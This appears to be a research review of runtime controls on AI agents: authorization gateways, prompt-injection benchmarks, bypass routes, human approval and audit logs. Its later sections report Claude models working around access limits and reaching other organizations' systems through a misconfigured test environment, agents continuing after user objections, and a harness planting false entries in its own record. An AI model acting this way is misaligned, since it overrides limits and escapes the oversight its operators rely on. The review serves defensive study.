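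Yuan and colleagues suggest making exceptions for particular tools. Exempting a reporting tool that often runs such queries could remove most of the false alarms, but an attacker could then use the same pattern through that tool.

Tallam's test of the Five-Plane policy engine was narrower, checking whether it calculates delegated authority correctly. The engine gave the right answer for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the delegator did not hold. It therefore follows its own definition of authority. The test doesn't show whether a company's policies would be right, or how often they would obstruct an agent in real use, because Tallam simulated both the agent and the enforcement planes.

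A check can also give the wrong result if the requester's identity hasn't been verified. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway, aiAuthZ, that requires every message to include a code computed with the user's secret key. The gateway links each tool call to the latest message it has verified, so an outsider can't gain the owner's permissions by claiming to be the owner.

Kodathala compared versions of the gateway's rules on nine cases from an earlier study in which researchers attacked live agents. The full rules blocked all nine, while rules that examined only a call's arguments blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the owner was allowed to do, so nothing in the arguments was wrong. The results are good evidence for verifying identity, but they don't rank products because Kodathala reimplemented the rival approaches in simplified form.

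The models' own refusals were a poor substitute for the gateway. In a separate test with eight attack scenarios, the 14 models that completed all eight each refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused half. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call in any of five runs. The gateway blocked every dangerous call, but Kodathala notes that this was guaranteed because the policy denied those tools to the person making the request.

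### Results on public benchmarks

A public benchmark makes it harder for developers to pick attacks that their own system can stop. The most widely used here is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security tests in simulated email, banking and travel systems. The attacks are instructions hidden in the data the agent reads.

Some of the systems below apply fixed rules. In the banking test, aiAuthZ's main rule allowed payments only to known payees. CaMeL, a 2025 design whose results Tallam cites, restricts where untrusted data can go. Others also use a model's judgement. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which combines fixed rules with a classifier trained on past runs and sends ambiguous cases to a language model. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system with several layers of checks, including a model that judges ambiguous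 actions. Its developers used their own test suite, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the other systems.

| System | Test | Effect on attacks | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | AgentDojo banking, two models, 20 pairs of task and attack per condition | None succeeded with or without it; it blocked seven calls made for the attacker | Completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% |
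| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Prevents forbidden data flows by design | Completed tasks fell from 84% to 77% |
| Agent-Sentry | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Stopped 94.3% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded | Stopped 4.9% of harmless runs |
| Parallax, default setting | Its own 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions | Stopped 98.9% | Stopped none |
| Parallax, strictest setting | The same | Stopped 100% | Stopped 36% |

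In the aiAuthZ test, the gateway followed a sensible rule but refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. That one refusal accounts for the whole drop of 20 percentage points, so the test must have contained very few ordinary tasks, and the true drop could be much smaller or larger. Neither model completed an attack without the gateway, so on this test the gateway obstructed ordinary work and had no measurable benefit.

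Rules and models tend to fail on different cases. A list of known payees fails whenever a new supplier needs payment, so a company can plan an exception process. The three attacks that Parallax missed at its default setting were actions that its evaluator classified as harmless, such as deleting a temporary file. At the strictest setting, Parallax caught them but also stopped 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

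*AIRGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in a system that checks an agent's authority before each action. Of the attacks from the AgentTrap benchmark, 8.8% succeeded with one GPT model and 9.9% with another, compared with 18.7% to 26.4% under two other defences. The most common reason attacks still succeeded was that the check did not classify the decisive action as risky.

Published false-alarm rates can also be measured per call or per run. Aegis's 1.2% is a share of calls, while Agent-Sentry's 4.9% is a share of whole runs. If false alarms were independent, Aegis would raise at least one false alarm in 4.7% of four-call runs (1 − 0.988⁴). The two systems may therefore interrupt legitimate work about equally often.

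A company can combine the methods by applying rules to every call and using a model to review only the doubtful ones. *AgentTrust* (2026) does this with 170 rules. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) instead draws up a plan from the user's request before the task begins, and uses a model to review calls that depart from the plan. Both designs save time and money, but the model never examines a harmful call that the rules or the plan allowed.

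The benchmarks are weakest on the kind of leak that concerns Kaptein and colleagues, in which two steps are each permitted but cause harm together. *AgentTrust* has detectors for seven such sequences, but existing tests that judge each action separately could not measure how much those detectors help.

### Speed under load

In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. A model commonly takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

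With a 32-clause policy, the Five-Plane engine took an average of 5 to 15 microseconds per decision, depending on the length of the delegation chain. This excludes the time the enforcement planes take to act, such as by issuing a credential or filtering a search. Tallam expects the data plane to be the main source of overhead in a full system.

Neither test shows what happens when many agents request decisions at once. Shaw measured this for Oathpost, which records each decision before answering. On one laptop, Oathpost made a median of 58.5 decisions a second for a single customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. Across five repetitions, the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second. Recording took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and Oathpost must write each customer's records one at a time.

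100,000 calls spread evenly over a day average about 1.2 a second. If they all came within one hour, the rate would be about 28 a second, which is below the median but above the slowest repetition. A company should therefore test a check at peak load, when many agents start work together.

Overload can let calls run unchecked. Each Oathpost worker process accepts at most 64 requests at a time and rejects any more without recording a decision. To the agent's program, a rejection looks the same as an outage. After any retries, an agent set to fail open runs the call anyway and leaves only a marker that no decision exists. An attacker who could make an agent send a burst of calls might therefore get some past the check.

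### Actions that never reach the check

Kodathala also tested the gateway with two agent platforms whose own command, file and web tools remained switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action through those built-in tools and never contacted the gateway, so improving the gateway's rules would not have helped.

The strongest protection in aiAuthZ is to keep passwords and other credentials off the agent's computer. For an email, this works as follows:

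1. The agent asks to send the email and refers to the mail password by a name, without having the password itself.
2. The gateway, on a separate computer, verifies the user and applies the policy.
3. If the policy allows the email, the gateway inserts the password and forwards the request to the mail server.

By default, aiAuthZ only returns a decision and relies on the agent's program to obey it. If the company switches on forwarding, the gateway can insert the credentials itself. The company must also remove any copies left on the agent's computer, so that an agent that contacts the mail server directly has no password to offer. The policy is on the gateway's computer, where the agent can't read or change it.

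The company also has to close any routes around the checks. Kodathala provides a network configuration that makes the gateway the agent's only way out, and a program that searches the agent's settings for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. Companies should run this program whenever they change the agent, since an update could switch a tool back on. Aegis works inside the agent's client software, and its developers state that it does not cover calls made outside that software.

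Tallam proposes measuring coverage as the share of the seven Five-Plane decision points at which software can intervene. A platform that allows intervention only when the agent commits an action would score one out of seven. The score usefully measures how early the engine can act, but a company could score seven out of seven and still leave a second, unchecked route to its mail server.

In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) report on a gateway used commercially on a platform for companies with several brands and locations. They call bypassing it "architecturally impossible". They report that agents completed 88.9% of tasks and that 0.5% involved risky actions without review. Risky actions can go unreviewed even if every action passes through the gateway, because the software must also recognize which actions need review.

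Taken literally, the paper's formula for choosing a level of review assigns the middle level to every task that changes data, including tasks that change many records at once. According to the paper's text, those bulk changes should get the strictest level. The system can raise the level during a task, which may catch some of these cases.

Even when every route around the checks is closed, an outage can still disrupt them. Shaw tested what happened when the database crashed, the decision point stopped or the store of recent call counts failed. Across 17,810 calls, agents that had to obey the policy and were set to fail closed never ran a call without a recorded approval. This result doesn't extend to agents left on Oathpost's default setting, which fails open.

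Failing closed can block legitimate work. In a larger set of tests with deliberate faults, 3.6% of decisions came after the client's two-second deadline. An agent set to fail closed would have refused those calls, including any that the policy allowed. Failing closed is usually the right choice for a payment, but a company might reasonably accept an unchecked search of public documents.

### A test for bypass

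An action that bypasses a gateway leaves no entry in the gateway's log. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes looking for bypasses in the log of the resource the agent acted on. This test is part of AAM/5C, a reference model for company systems in which agents make some decisions.

Over a chosen period, the company compares the resource's log of agent actions with the enforcement point's log of admitted actions and with the record of authorizations. For a mail server, the comparison could produce these results:

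| Mail server | Enforcement point | Authorization | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent | Admitted | Issued | The check worked as intended |
| Email sent | No entry | Issued | Bypass, even though the email was authorized |
| Email sent | No entry | None | Bypass |
| Email sent | Admitted | None | The enforcement point admitted an unauthorized email |
| No email | Admitted | Issued | No bypass; the email may have failed to send |

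The system fails the test if even one action bypasses the enforcement point. This is strict but sensible, because an agent that can send an authorized email by another route can probably send an unauthorized one the same way.

Goujon separates two claims that vendors could easily treat as one. An engineer can establish from the design that an enforcement point working as specified admits only actions that have an authorization. The company has to measure whether any actions bypass the enforcement point, because that depends on the whole installation. Goujon sets a target of zero bypasses but reports no measurements.

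The comparison works only if the company can tell the agent's actions from everyone else's. If an agent sends email through an employee's account, the mail server's log may not show which messages came from the agent, so each agent should have its own account. The comparison covers only resources whose logs the company collects. Payment, email and customer systems would be a good place to start. The company could confirm that the comparison works by sending a harmless test email that bypasses the gateway.

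### Workarounds and an open connection

Agents sometimes try to get around restrictions without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In two of the four kinds of behaviour it describes, Claude got around limits on what it could reach. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which removes the route instead of relying on the model to respect a limit.

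The report doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary business use, but it gives companies a reason to be more cautious after the gateway blocks an action. The gateway could then watch for further attempts at the same goal or pause the task.

A more serious case involved a test environment that everyone believed was cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

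Anthropic's search for these incidents was slow and incomplete at first. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three, but missed a group of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

These laboratory tests lacked the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so they provide little evidence of how often a company's purchasing agent would do such a thing. The boundary failure is more widely relevant because any company can misconfigure a network. An automatic check for outgoing connections from an environment that should have none could have revealed the problem much sooner than a search of transcripts.

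### Five proposals compared on enforceability

A rule can meet all of Koch's conditions for enforcement by software and still end up only in a log or a staff manual. The five proposals differ in how much they leave to logs and manuals.

| Proposal | Blocked | Only recorded | Left to procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 with the AI Controls Matrix | Whatever the company's own software stops; AIUC-1 expects validation of tool calls and limits on their rate or value | Tool calls, for later review | Choosing the limits, vetting suppliers, responding to breaches |
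| Five-Plane architecture | Actions beyond the delegation chain's authority, or for which a synchronous plane fails | Failures of slower planes, which report after the action | Writing policies, classifying irreversible actions, closing other routes |
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Calls that pass through the toolkit and that a loaded rule denies | Calls that run with a warning | Loading the rules, switching on strict mode, withdrawing old credentials |
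| Signed-receipt designs | In CATP and Salfeld-Nebgen's hub, actions the policy refuses; in Sello, nothing | In Sello, completed actions at participating services | Checking receipts, protecting keys, persuading services to take part |
| CASE | Releases that fail the gate, spending above a cap, traffic that a circuit breaker cuts | Sizes of error cascades | Kill-switch drills, staffing, review of sampled decisions |

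The Five-Plane architecture would block the widest range of individual actions, but this advantage depends on agent platforms that let it intervene early. Microsoft's toolkit blocks a narrower range but is available now. With either, a company would need to add aiAuthZ's protections against bypass, especially keeping credentials away from the agent.

Sello's receipts could serve as the resource's records in Goujon's comparison, even when another company owns the resource, because the service that receives the agent's request writes them. A receipt with no matching entry in the gateway's log would show that the request bypassed the gateway. Sello appears weakest in the table because it doesn't block anything.

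AIUC-1 leaves the choice of software to the company, but a buyer could ask the experts who run its quarterly tests to try every route to the payment and email systems and then compare the logs. That would test the installation the buyer uses.

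## Whether human approval works as a control

Most of these frameworks send hard cases to a person. Koch's does so by default for ambiguous or high-impact decisions. Telukunta and colleagues argue that unaided oversight must fail as agents multiply, because their behaviour grows more varied while the supervisors' capacity stays fixed.

In practice the two positions overlap. Koch lists needless escalations and extra review work among the costs a company should measure, and CASE keeps approval gates for high-consequence actions. But Koch's method lets a company send doubtful cases to a person without first showing that the person can handle them, whereas CASE would block a deployment until the company has shown that its supervisors have enough capacity.

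### Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety

The argument in CASE rests on a law that the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law concerns variety, which is the number of different states something can take. Roughly, if each disturbance needs a different response, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. For example, a thermostat that can only switch on the heating can't keep a room at 20 degrees in a heatwave.

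Ashby derives the law from a game. One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, then

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

With nine disturbances and three responses, there will be at least three different outcomes, however well the regulator plays.

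Rejecting a purchase order prevents the payment whether the vendor is fake, the price is wrong or the quantity is absurd. An approver therefore doesn't need a different response for each fault, but still has to tell bad orders from good ones, which takes time and attention.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the law to what a regulator will do rather than what it can do. It also treats the size and frequency of disturbances separately. A reviewer who can judge any single order may still fail when 500 arrive in an hour.

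### CASE's two conditions

Telukunta and colleagues state their capacity condition as

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

V_human is the variety of behaviour that supervisors can handle, V_agents is the variety of the agents' behaviour, and G is the gain from tools such as automated triage and summaries. The condition must hold at the busiest moment, not on average. The paper presents this condition as a test of whether the human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act is genuine.

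The paper also gives a condition in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, and H(O) is the entropy of the oversight system. H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the behaviour that remains once the overseers' response is known. The inequality H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O) holds for any two discrete variables, so it places no special demand on oversight. Its right side is the mutual information of A and O, which also equals H(O) − H(O | A). Since H(O | A) is never negative, the mutual information can't exceed H(O).

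Suppose half of an agent's requests are harmful. A is whether a request is harmful, and O is the reviewer's decision:

| Reviewer | H(O) | H(A) − H(A \| O) | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Always decides correctly | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Always decides wrongly | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The condition therefore can't distinguish good oversight from bad. Ashby's law can rule some regulators out because it includes the outcome. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it on a logarithmic scale:

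V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

E is the outcome to protect, D the disturbances, R the responses, and K the effect of any buffer that absorbs disturbances. If every decision must be correct, V(E) is 0, and without a buffer the reviewer in the table needs at least one bit of variety. A reviewer who approves everything has no variety and so fails this requirement. The requirement is only a minimum, because a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin meets it.

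One way to test human approval is to give reviewers faulty requests and count how many they stop. Ashby likewise judged regulating systems by their results. To choose between two water baths, he would expose both to similar disturbances for a day and buy the one with the steadier temperature.

The capacity condition, unlike the entropy one, could turn out to be false, but the CASE paper gives no unit for variety and no worked calculation. It acknowledges that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate, and none of its three studies measured the condition. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), which CASE cites, uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-off audit alone can't oversee a fleet of agents, and describes this as an application of the law, not a proof. CASE's claim that unaided oversight must fail is also an application of the law and not a proof.

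### How many hours review takes

If agents escalate 2,000 actions a day for human approval and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take 100 hours a day. A company would need 17 people, each reviewing for six hours a day. Together they could handle 340 requests an hour, so if 500 arrived in one hour, 160 would still be waiting at the end of it.

Triage and batching reduce the total:

| Arrangement | Items to review | Time per item | Total |
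|---|---|---|---|
| Review every escalation separately | 2,000 | 3 minutes | 100 hours |
| Let software clear 80% | 400 | 3 minutes | 20 hours |
| Also group the remainder into batches of ten | 40 | 12 minutes | 8 hours |

As a rough proxy, G is 100/8 = 12.5, but this measures only hours saved and doesn't account for errors caught. Batching leaves 72 seconds for each request, and a reviewer may overlook one odd order among nine ordinary ones. Batching can also help reviewers, since two halves of a split purchase are easier to spot side by side.

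Triage adds a second way to miss a harmful request, because the software may not send it to a reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. Triage software that missed 17% of harmful requests would improve safety only if reviewers, with fewer requests to check, caught over a fifth more of the harmful ones they received (1/0.83 ≈ 1.2).

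The review load also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 2,000 tasks a day and three minutes per review, the difference is 9.6 hours of review a day.

### What reviewers approve and what they miss

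Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. They may be reading plans more carefully, or just disagreeing with them more often.

Experiments with planted problems are more informative. Anthropic hired testers and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers code that passed the visible checks but contained a defect (*Looks Fine to Me*). Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes exceeded its task, for example by reading their bank transactions (*Do User-Authored Permission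 Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted problem | Stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden defect in each of 71 tasks | 39% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people | Seven unrequested actions each | 59.6% |

The problems were too different to compare these rates directly. The unrequested actions in Yan's study included calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic compared them with a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands, and it sells the product that includes this classifier. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

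Reviewers seem to catch a smaller share of dangerous commands as approval requests add up. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would explain this, but Anthropic doesn't say in the article whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have fixed a defect. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers left the defect in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Python beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

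A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect.

They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect, and programming differs from approving a purchase, but three minutes may still be too little for a complicated request. Reviewing 2,000 escalations at 10.8 minutes each would take 360 hours.

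Sending people fewer approval requests doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one better. Yan had another 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Participants felt about equally in control under both arrangements.

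As Claude Code users gain experience, they partly replace advance approval with intervening later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9% of the agent's turns. Intervening later may suit code, which is usually easy to restore, but not emails or payments.

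For human approval to work as a control, an objection must also stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that in 25 of 42 incidents with less autonomous agents, the agent continued even though the user had objected. The gateway should therefore enforce the refusal instead of leaving it to the agent.

### Approving an action, a risk class or a batch

A company can require human approval for every action or only for high-risk ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three classes: the agent carries out routine actions and logs them, notifies the user of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval of high-risk ones. Cheng and colleagues propose that companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports the same advice from an Amazon Web Services study based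 on interviews with 154 executives.

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests letting software learn which actions to approve from the ones the user always approves. This is risky when users approve 97% of requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company would do better to base the classes on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

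With a bounded batch, a person approves a group of actions within fixed limits, such as up to 40 orders before Friday from three named vendors, costing at most EUR 20,000 in total. The limit on the total guards against attackers who split a payment into small pieces. In tests described in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this attack always succeeded without such a limit and never with one.

| Form | Evidence it leaves | What it can miss |
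|---|---|---|
| Every action | The action, approver, decision and time for each request | Harm spread over several actions; errors by tired reviewers |
| High-risk class only | The same for high-risk requests, plus the classification rules and a log of the other actions | Harmful actions that the software classified as low-risk |
| Bounded batch | One approval with its limits, and a record of each action counted against them | A harmful action within the limits |

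None of these records shows what the approver understood. Even an approval tied to a command's exact arguments can be uninformed. In 31 of the reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

Recording the approver's activity doesn't show whether they read what they approved. Dissanayake and colleagues found that typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish programmers who fixed a defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed it spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading, but a log would show the same inactivity if they had taken a break.

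A company can test its reviewers by planting harmful requests and setting the gateway to block them even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers rejected 60 of 100 planted requests over three months, their true rejection rate for similar requests would probably be between 50% and 69%. CASE already calls for companies to measure the quality of their approval gates, and this rate would be one measure. It would describe the reviewers as a group, so it couldn't show whether the manager who approved a disputed payment had read the request.

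## What an audit log can and cannot prove

A company that tests its reviewers still has to show a customer or regulator that someone approved a particular email. It usually offers its logs and a general statement such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a statement until the company makes it more precise, and proves that a log written by the agent's own team is never enough to support it.

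### Fixing the claim in advance

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. In Zhao's example, a company rewrites its statement about emails as a claim about one month: every email with an attachment that its document agent sent outside the company in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the email is sent, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient.

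The agent writes one of the three records, a log of its own actions. The authorization server, which the identity team runs, logs the grants. The mail gateway, which the IT department runs, logs every delivery. The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The records cover every email in the claim, and each one met the policy |
| Contradicted | The records establish that at least one email violated the policy |
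| Undecidable | Anything else; the auditor names the missing record |

Zhao adapts this from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks an organization's statement against set criteria. Before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Agreeing on the rule early also stops a company from reinterpreting its policy after finding a problematic email.

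The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments. A company could narrow a claim until it is almost certain to be true, so a buyer should compare the audited claim with the advertised one.

### The March emails in five states of evidence

Zhao invented five sets of records to show how the verdict depends on the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Finding |
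|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | Matching entries for one email in all three logs | That email met the policy |
| C | A delivered email with a confirmation in the agent's chat interface, but no grant in a complete grant log | March claim contradicted |
| D | An email for which the agent's log names no grant, and a grant log with that hour missing | That email undecidable |
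| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | Fourth email undecidable |

The settings in state A can't prove or disprove a claim about March, but they do show that the agent can write to any address. This is a design weakness because the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer.

In state B, the authorization server recorded an employee's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs. These records are strong evidence because three separate components wrote them, but they cover only one email.

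State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's account, but the agent's interface wrote that entry. A faulty or manipulated agent could have written it without anyone clicking a button. A grant is stronger evidence because the authorization server issues it and keeps its own record of what the person approved. A draft standard from the IETF (2026), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, forbids agents from treating a confirmation in their own interface as sufficient authorization.

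This one email contradicts the March claim, even if every other email complied. It doesn't show that the employee objected to sending it. The finding also requires a grant log that is complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant. Otherwise, the grant may have existed but be missing from the log.

State D has this problem because the company lost an hour of the grant log while moving it to new storage. An auditor who reported a policy violation would be treating missing records as evidence that the email broke policy. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate failure. But a company might still prefer "undecidable" to "contradicted", which gives it a reason to be careless with its logs. A buyer could remove that incentive with a contract that treats an undecidable claim as a failed one.

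In state E, the signature and hash chain authenticate the three entries in the agent's log, but they can't reveal a fourth email that is missing from the log. The agent may have sent it by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent it.

### Two histories with the same records

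Better analysis of the agent's log would not settle the question about the fourth email. Zhao proves this with a model in which the agent and the team that runs it write their own log, and may omit actions but never invent them. Independent systems, such as the mail gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the agent's team can't alter or forge those records.

Let R(w) be the records an auditor reads if history w took place, and let f be the rule that turns records into a verdict. The rule has nothing else to go on, so

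if R(w₁) = R(w₂), then f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂))

Suppose an auditor uses only an agent's own log to check the claim that every email the agent sent had a valid grant. In history w₁, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In history w₂, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so "supported" would be wrong in w₂, "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, and the auditor can only correctly return "undecidable".

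In any history where the claim is true, adding one unapproved, unlogged email would make it false without changing the agent's log. A sound rule that reads only this log can therefore never return "supported". Zhao uses this argument to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent's actions.

One condition is that any unapproved email the agent sends must leave a trace in at least one record that the agent's team doesn't control. A gateway log meets this condition if every external email has to pass through the gateway. The auditor compares the gateway log with the agent's log, looking for delivered emails that the agent didn't log and logged emails that the gateway never delivered.

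The evidence must also tie each approval to the action's arguments. Suppose the authorization server records that an employee approved "send email" but omits the recipient. If the employee approved an email to the outside lawyer, the approval record would be the same whether the agent sent it to the lawyer or to a journalist, so the record can't support a claim that people approve the recipients. A single approval for a batch meets this requirement if it lists the recipient and every attachment.

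Finally, the auditor has to establish completeness separately from integrity. If the agent's team never submitted an entry for email c, the log's signatures, hash chain and outside anchors will all still verify.

Shaw produced this kind of loss with a crash rather than deception, by setting Oathpost's database to confirm each write before saving it to disk and then crashing it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log, but every hash chain still verified. Shaw found the losses by comparing the log with the clients' own lists of answers. Using the same comparison under the normal setting, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs with deliberate faults and 155,946 requests.

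Numbering log entries can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for groups of agents in which each monitored channel has its own independent recorder that numbers entries in order, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. An email sent through an unmonitored channel never gets a number, so the company still has to know about every channel.

The three conditions matter more for supporting the March claim than for contradicting it. One delivered email and a complete grant log can contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every email. Even meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee support, because an agent may still be able to bypass the gateway.

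### Estimating what every log missed

Zhao's argument concerns verdicts that can never be wrong, but auditors usually accept some risk of error. A company with several imperfect logs may be able to estimate how much the logs missed.

Comparing two logs can give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Suppose the gateway log lists 90 emails, the agent's log lists 80, and 72 appear in both. The agent's log then contains 80% of the emails in the gateway log. If it also contains 80% of all the emails the agent sent, the agent sent 100. The two logs together list 98 different emails, so about two are missing from both.

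*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested a method of this kind on a system whose logs lose records on their own. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. The study excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. When the method used only the two activity logs, without a record of the system's final state, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

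The simple calculation assumes that the logs lose entries independently. If a team deliberately hides the same emails from both logs, the estimate will be too low, so the method is better suited to measuring unreliable logging than to catching concealment.

### When the independent writer is wrong

Zhao's proofs take the independent writers' accuracy as given. If that assumption fails, the verdict can be wrong in either direction:

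| Failure | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The gateway fails to record an unapproved email | The auditor wrongly supports the claim |
| The grant log loses a valid grant, and nobody notices | The auditor wrongly contradicts the claim |
| The gateway attributes a person's email to the agent | The auditor wrongly contradicts the claim |
| Someone else uses the approver's account | The auditor accepts an approval that the approver never gave |
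| The gateway's administrators collude with the agent's team | The records can be made to fit either verdict |

In Zhao's example, the identity team and the IT department could collude with the agent's team because all three work for the same company. The two departments' records are independent enough for an internal audit, but a customer suing the company has reason to want an outside record, such as the recipient's mail log.

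*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit's independence instead of treating it as all or nothing. The grades cover who performs the audit, which underlying technology the auditor relies on, and where the evidence comes from. In the paper's model, an internal audit that relies on the provider's own logs and the same family of AI models as the agent finds nothing in the worst case. Publishing the grades would help buyers notice when an AI auditor shares the blind spots of the agent it checks.

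### A test with planted omissions and inventions

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outside record exposes false entries in practice. It studied coding agents, each of which runs inside a harness, a program that both carries out the model's tool calls and writes the record of the run.

The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made it falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected, because aider computed the hashes from the false entries.

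The researchers kept a separate ledger outside the harness that recorded every request to the model and every reply, the programs the agent started, and the files it changed. They then automatically compared this ledger with aider's record. Anything found only in the ledger was a possible omission, and anything found only in aider's record was a possible invention. The comparison exposed all 28 falsifications.

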